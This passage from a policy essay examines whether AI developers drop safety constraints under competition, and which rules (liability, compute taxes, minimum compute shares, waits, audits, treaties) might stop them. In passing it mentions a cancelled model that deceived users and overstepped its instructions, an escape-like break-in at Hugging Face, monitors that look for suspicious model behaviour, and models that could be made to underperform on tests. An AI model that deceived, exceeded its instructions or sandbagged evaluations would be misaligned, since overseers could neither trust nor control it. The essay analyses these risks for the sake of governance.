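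OpenAI gave up the revenue the cancelled model would have earned and much of the value of the compute used to train it. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If the cancellation set OpenAI back about a month, the earlier rough formula gives a loss of between $0.2 billion and $2.2 billion, depending on how many customers stay with whichever developer they choose.

The real loss was probably smaller, because customers would not have wanted a model that deceived them and overstepped its instructions. OpenAI's own customers were the most directly at risk, so the third premise barely applies and the argument gives little reason to expect OpenAI would have released the model. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the August pause, which mainly protected outsiders.

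In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Whether OpenAI lost ground

OpenAI gained on Anthropic while pausing training, paying for monitoring and cancelling a model. Its share of the two companies' combined run rate rose from 38% in August 2026 to 46% in November.

The gain does not show that restraint cost OpenAI nothing. OpenAI already had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1. Demand for Astra was so high in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Some of the chips that ran monitors could presumably have served those customers. If OpenAI turned away 100,000 subscribers (an invented figure) for a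 year, it would have lost $240 million in revenue, or about 0.6% of its August run rate.

In November, OpenAI said that its decision to pause training and testing of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. Any effect on its models may take longer than three months to appear, since the largest training run would have produced a later generation. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways, and continued to rely mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, though one reviewer's preference cannot establish that the pause was responsible.

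### Steps Anthropic has taken alone

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 for its more capable models. These included stronger security and filters against chemical and biological weapons. The first version of the filters added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running a model. No law required the filters, and most customers gained nothing from them. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to introduce the ASL-3 protections "unilaterally and at reasonable costs". Some other companies then added similar filters, so at least one constraint that made models noticeably more expensive to run spread from a developer to its rivals.

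Anthropic did not visibly fall behind its competitors. Its estimated run rate grew more than sixfold between January and August 2026, and by April it had overtaken OpenAI in business customers. It might have grown faster without the filters, but the effect would be hard to detect when growth was that fast.

The 2026 policy includes other steps that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. Anthropic intends to log all critical activity in its AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by its own models. This will use compute that could have gone to research or customers. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of these reports. According to Mowshowitz, by December it had taken further steps on its own towards the legislation its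 chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November.

Most of these steps are easier to reverse than the old promise to pause. Anthropic calls the aims in its safety roadmap public goals rather than "hard commitments", although it says it will try not to lower them merely because it cannot reach them. A company that keeps its monitors running while profits are high may turn them off if competition gets closer.

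### What developers say about the incentive

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment, Anca Dragan.

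The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, particularly for AI systems that help build their own successors. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

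Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted the government involved because a developer that slowed down alone might lose ground to less careful rivals, and nobody could easily check that it had slowed. Neutral rules with outside verification would deal with both problems. This is close to the fifth premise, but the signatories' support for pacing also suggests that many of them would accept a limit if it bound everyone. In that respect, they resemble players in a stag hunt more than companies indifferent to the danger.

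In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and fellow chief executives Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios later reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). At an earlier staff meeting, Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui, who noted that agreement might be hard to reach. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people understand the stakes.

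Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" and to argue for international rules on "when and how development should slow or stop".

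Altman also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI followed that principle strictly, it would slow down whenever its own models required it, whatever its rivals did. It could still want them to slow down too, because their models also create risks for OpenAI. In November the company acknowledged the commercial pressure more openly in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to ai-today.org's summary, the post argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The post itself also defended competition as a source of progress and choice and as a protection against concentrated power.

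Critics doubted that the calls would change much. Mills cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that investors and companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers will have to earn a profit on their share. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the leading companies could force a slowdown themselves by not using their computing power to improve their models. None of them did so in September, when OpenAI alone launched three models. They agreed to the White House accord on audits and internal controls, but it did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

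A developer gives up much less by calling for a common rule than by slowing down alone. A developer that expects no agreement can support one safely, and one that is ahead might benefit from a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. The statements show that many people inside these companies believe the incentive exists, but they are poor evidence of how strong it is.

### What the cases cannot show

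Developers have good reason to announce restraint and to keep quiet when they abandon it, so the public record probably overrepresents restraint. The shortfall in OpenAI's pledge became known because people spoke to Kahn anonymously, at some risk. Former employees had signed agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this provision and he was embarrassed by it.

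Gan points out that even an outsider with access to a company's computers might not notice if the company moved chips from safety research to capability research, because the two are hard to tell apart.

Loosening a safety rule may also improve it. In 2024, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive safety assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced staff to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough work. Testing less often also saves compute and staff time. Both reasons may have mattered, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each one did. Outsiders also can't separate the reasons for the 2026 revision, which Anthropic attributed both to competition and to what it had learned about measuring dangerous abilities.

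Companies also have reasons to blame their rivals. "Our competitors would not stop" sounds more responsible than "we wanted the revenue", and a prediction that rivals will be reckless is hard to disprove. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, the situation it feared had not occurred, so no one could check a particular rival's conduct. Conversely, a company may credit its concern for safety when it cancels a model that customers would have disliked anyway.

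All of these cases come from two companies, and the most expensive acts of restraint came within about three months of a serious incident. The cases show that a developer can accept a large constraint while competing hard and still grow. It is unknown how long a developer would keep such a constraint in a year without a serious incident, with a rival gaining on it.

The table gives the answers for each case. A dash means that the question does not apply.

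| Case | Did the developer weaken a constraint? | Was competition the reason? | Did rivals follow? | Did restraint cost it ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge, 2023–24 | Yes, according to Kahn's sources, though the pledge was vague | Possibly, but OpenAI gave no reason | No sign of it | – |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Only on paper, with no known use | Yes, stated | Unclear | – |
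| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Yes, it dropped the unconditional promise to pause | Yes, stated alongside other reasons | No sign of it | – |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | No, it added constraints | – | Not visibly | No, it gained on Anthropic |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No, it gave up a release | – | No sign of it | No visible loss by November |
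| Anthropic's weapons filters, from May 2025 | No, it added a constraint | – | Yes, some added similar filters | No visible loss |

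## What would change the incentive

Engineers can reduce the incentive to skip some safeguards by making them less burdensome, but they can do little about constraints meant to slow development. Governments can make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, hold them all to the same rule, or make it hard to drop a constraint in secret.

### Damages for near misses

In the earlier example with a $500 million gain, the developer dropped the constraint because it bore only 5% of the harm. It would have kept the constraint if it had borne more than 25%. In 2024, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed raising the developer's share through US tort law, under which victims sue for compensation. Under his proposal, developers of advanced AI would face strict liability. Courts could also award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when an accident could easily have been far worse.

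Adding an extra payment to the damages for smaller accidents is meant to make developers account for catastrophes that no company could pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off a monitor creates a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 million and a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The developer expects to pay $100,000 a year for accidents. Society expects to lose another $100 million a year from catastrophes, but the developer ignores most of that because it could never pay the full damages. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, which a company worth $1.2 trillion can pay, the developer's expected bill would rise by 1% of that, or $100 million a year.

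The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a case for such damages, because it did modest harm and a similar escape by a stronger model might do much more. But $10 billion is 1,000 times the compensation in the example, and the US Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. The method also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first, so courts would have no earlier harm to punish if a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage.

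A small developer could not pay $10 billion, so Weil would also make insurance compulsory. An insurer liable for the punitive damages would charge more to a developer without monitors, or refuse to cover it, which would prevent it from operating. Insurers have tried to exclude AI from coverage, which suggests they have little interest in that role.

### A price on compute

A tax on chips would make all AI development more expensive. Jensen and colleagues find that this makes AI safer only under one condition. In their model, each developer buys compute and spends an amount *x* on performance and an amount *y* on safety. Its results are

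performance = *B* × *x*^*β*

odds of avoiding a disaster = *A* × *y*^*α* / performance^*θ*.

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, while *α* and *β* measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more compute. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves. When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. With identical developers, this makes disasters less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

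The table starts with a developer that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and sets *α* and *β* to 0.5. It assumes the developer always divides its compute the same way.

| *θ* | Chance of disaster if a higher price halves its compute | Chance if a lower price doubles its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 13.6% |

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate *θ*, but they cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained to be helpful. This gives some support to the case for cheap compute.

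A tax on compute would also apply to the chips that run monitors. If the tax raised the price of compute by 50%, a developer would save 50% more by switching off its monitors. The government could exempt safety work, but developers would then have a reason to label more of their work as safety work. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of spending the revenue on safety research instead.

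### When help for a careful developer backfires

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a modest compute discount for one developer often makes a disaster more likely, because the favoured developer uses some of its savings to improve performance and its rival cuts safety to keep up. A government or cloud company that gives cheap compute to the developer it trusts most could therefore increase the risk. Cloud companies already offer discounts to favoured partners, as Microsoft did for OpenAI.

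A very large discount has the opposite effect. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can be careful without losing the prize, and the chance of disaster approaches zero as that developer's compute becomes free. This result assumes the prize has a fixed value. A developer that wanted better AI for its own sake would have a reason to hurry even without a rival. The policy would also leave one company in control of the market.

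Helping the more cautious developer is best if only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy, but it can do harm when the two differ only slightly. If one developer is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the less cautious one is often better, because a comfortable lead gives that developer less reason to cut corners and its cautious rival will cut few anyway. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically on a limited set of cases but did not prove them.

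Weak regulation can also reduce safety. In a 2025 model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, one company creates a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. If a mild safety standard applies only to the second company, the first can leave more of the safety work to it, and the final product may be less safe than with no standard. A stronger standard for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

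### Minimum shares of compute

If the same rule applies to every developer, none can get ahead by dropping a constraint without breaking the rule. The AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, suggests requiring every US developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. In its calculations, the group assumes that these minimums start once AI can fully automate software engineering.

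The AI Futures Project wants developers to publish their safety research because regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capability research. A developer that used the 25% meant for safety to improve its models would be the only one paying for work that all its competitors could use. However, researchers might avoid experiments on a company's newest systems to protect its secrets, which would make their work less relevant to those systems. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5%, allowing exceptions for sensitive code, and raising the share once the rules work.

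Developers might also try to get around the customer minimum, for example by selling computing time to an outside company that uses the developer's models to produce training data, then buying the data back. The proposal would stop developers from buying such data and from training on their customers' data.

In Gan's takeoff model, these minimums would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33 and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 12%, with 5% of compute going to capability research and 25% to safety. If the published safety research advanced capability as much as another 5% of compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the period would last about 28 months and the probability would be about 19%. These are rough calculations from Gan's equations, and they assume that safety research is as effective when developers have to publish it.

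The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself, perhaps to an average of about 1% per company per month. Under such a limit, a developer would have a reason to keep its models' reasoning readable even if that made them much less efficient, because lower risk would let it develop faster. Fixed compute shares don't create this incentive. But outside assessors would have to estimate the risk, companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can check compute shares with much less judgment.

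### Taking the chips from customers

The minimums would take compute away from capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers taking it from customers instead, which would not delay new capabilities. Customers would lose about 2.1 months' worth of average service over the 18-month takeoff period.

If the developer does more of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A starting probability of 25% falls to 14%. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge makes every later model safer. Customers also lose less when services are cut early, before the models they use become much stronger. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also reduces capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

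Whether capability research should give up compute for safety depends on whether its chips can serve customers after the takeoff period. If they can, a delay keeps a lot of compute from customers, who lose less if the safety compute comes from their share during the takeoff period. If the chips suit only training, a delay takes little compute from customers, and capability research should contribute too. The break-even point is when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period. Capability research should also contribute if it starts with more than 64% of compute. The lab that spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than customers would therefore probably take less from customers by drawing its safety compute from capability research.

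A competing developer should find it easier to accept a rule that takes compute from customers, because the developer would lose revenue but keep its place in the race. However, Gan's model has only one developer, which obeys the regulator. A real developer that served fewer customers would lose some of them to its rivals, so this rule, too, would have to apply to every developer.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

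In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. According to Parekh, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

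Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too short. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver should stop, not slow down a little.

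The effect of a wait depends on how fast models are improving. In Gan's takeoff model, research is ten times as fast with the final AI model as with the first. The table shows how much slower research would be with the newest model the rule allows than with the newest one available. The AI Futures Project suggested the nine-month wait.

| Wait | Slowdown after 9 months | Slowdown after 18 months |
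|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 27% |
| 90 days | 17% | 69% |
| 9 months | 34% | 85% |

These figures overstate the later slowdowns because they use the model's full-speed dates. Once a wait had slowed research, AI models would change less during that wait.

A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model for AI research does them little harm unless AI is already speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule for this reason. The wait would probably also let the public use the model before its developer could use it to speed up research, so rivals would see the model before it increased the developer's lead.

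Amodei believes that competition can spread safety measures as well as erode them. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this. Because researchers are scarce, a developer could plausibly benefit from restraint in this way, but the evidence is one chief executive's impression of his own company. The practices that recruits admire may also burden a developer less than the ones that slow it down.

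### Caps on training runs

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of AI, drafted an international treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would cap the number of operations a developer could use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. A developer could then gain a lead by training a larger model only if it hid the chips.

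A cap is easy to state and leaves existing models in use. But it would apply equally to safe and dangerous systems, so a developer that found a much safer way to train large models would gain nothing from the discovery. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the US lead and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. It could also give authoritarian governments new opportunities, although the researchers think the current path is worse in that respect.

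### Audits without a speed limit

The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers of oversight. As Mascellino describes them, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and make a board committee responsible for the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

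The accord gives companies some reason to keep monitors running, because an auditor should notice if they switch them off. But companies still benefit as much as before from finishing first, so the accord does nothing to discourage them from speeding up training.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gained 10 by dropping the constraint, whatever its rival did. A fine of more than 10 would therefore make it better to keep the constraint. An audit without a penalty doesn't change the payoffs. It could still help if rivals saw the results and could respond, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board.

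Trump told reporters that the companies that signed the AI accord "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord morally binding and promised to name someone to oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also says that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law. A law could add penalties, but it would have to go beyond those steps to limit the speed of AI development.

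### Making a breach visible

A developer is less likely to drop a constraint if its rivals will soon find out. In the earlier model of a moving safety threshold, a developer that raced in secret for six months gained a three-month lead. If auditors reported the change within two weeks, the lead would be about one week.

The AI Futures Project would place auditors inside the companies with the same access as privileged employees. They would check that compute reported as serving customers was actually used for that. AI systems could help with audits without exposing a company's secrets, because the company can erase their memories afterward. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might suffice. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

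Some uses of compute are easier to check than others. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips can help verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Neither method can distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments.

Countries would need stronger verification methods than companies, since a government could tamper with its own data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that measure the traffic between chips, and wants governments to prevent the growth of "dark compute", meaning chips not covered by any agreement. Much of this equipment still needs development. IFP, a US think tank, recommends faster work on verification technology and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body.

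### Why an agreement weakens with time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how much inspection a pause between two countries would need. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. With a 32% chance of getting caught, cheating is worth

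0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5,

the same as pausing. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most of it.

Inspectors have to find a breach before the cheating country catches up with the leader. The time this takes shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because each keeps adding chips and could use them all if it cheated. The table shows the average detection time that would give inspectors a 32% chance of finding a breach in time.

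| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time to find a breach | Is inspection worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months | Breaks even |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

The agreement can last at most 18.9 months, because after that deterring a breach costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If inspection cost half as much, the limit would rise to 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause. A joint commitment to safety research would extend the 18.9-month limit to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable. The AI Futures Project's plan calls for a five-year pause between the US and China, so it would need cheaper inspection, faster responses or both.

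The dates depend on illustrative payoffs that Gan chose. The model also treats a temporary lead as valuable. In its main example, the original leader restarts on schedule after a three-year pause and still finishes first, so a country that cared only about finishing first would have no reason to cheat. A level of inspection that removes the incentive to cheat still lets 68% of attempts succeed, which might be far too many for the public.

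Companies would probably need quicker inspection than countries, because they are closer together in AI development. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If a company needed only one month to catch up, inspectors would have to find a breach within 2.6 months on average, given the same payoffs, which embedded auditors could plausibly do.

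### Rules that protect the leaders

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The article also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected to the plan from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

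The objection has a sound basis, because audits and pauses can both favor the leading developers. An audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.03% of OpenAI's November revenue run rate but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in revenue. A pause would let the leaders keep their customers and better models while everyone behind them had to stop trying to catch up.

A rule can avoid much of this by applying only to the largest developers, or by limiting shares of compute, so that every developer gives up the same fraction. Amodei's wait should be most burdensome for a company that uses its own new models heavily in research, as Anthropic does, and would not burden a start-up with no frontier model. A rule that mainly burdens its supporters is hard to explain as an attempt to keep others out, although the supporters may have accepted a light version to avoid a stricter one.

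A rule may reduce the danger even if developers profit from it, and the sensible precaution is to keep them from writing it. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticising Trump for saying that no regulation is needed but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Rivals abroad

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so China would slow down too.

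Gan builds these estimates into the two-country model. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start and less as the gap closes. A leader that keeps at least 0.86% of its compute on capability research never falls behind, and the minimum shares above would leave 5% for that research. But the lead shrinks, which leaves less time to respond if the follower speeds up.

A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, which lowers it to 27%. The leader can't safely pause alone for longer than a year, but a two-year joint pause lowers the probability to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff period. If the follower's systems remain dangerous until it completes its own takeoff period, the two-year joint pause leaves the probability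 at 79%.

Some domestic rules can increase global danger if the follower keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk and a rule that developers use only older models for research both do this. They slow the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. The possible increase in danger is a serious objection to Amodei's wait if the wait applies only in the United States, though 60 to 90 days would have a smaller effect than the longer lag that the AI Futures Project proposed.

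Amodei wants the US to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged them to discuss a slower pace of development as well. A hotline doesn't limit either side, but a country that reports incidents promptly may be easier to trust to keep to a limit later.

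### Limits that better algorithms erode

Limits on compute become looser as developers learn to do more with each chip. If better algorithms doubled the effective compute of a chip every six months, a training run at a fixed cap would have 64 times the effective compute after three years. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. Such research is much harder to police than a large data centre.

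Minimum shares have the same problem. When total compute doubles every six months, 5% of the total after 20 months equals 50% of the original total. If algorithms improve at the same rate, this takes only 10 months. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring what models can do and raising the minimums if the models improve too fast. Developers could make their models do badly on the tests, but auditors with access to the training records would have a good chance of noticing.

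A complete pause on training would not stop all progress. Developers could generate training data for later use, and human researchers could still find more efficient ways to run models. Chips would also keep accumulating, so if the pause suddenly ended, development could be faster than it would have been without one. For an international pause, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep either side from using its stockpiled chips to race ahead if the agreement collapses.
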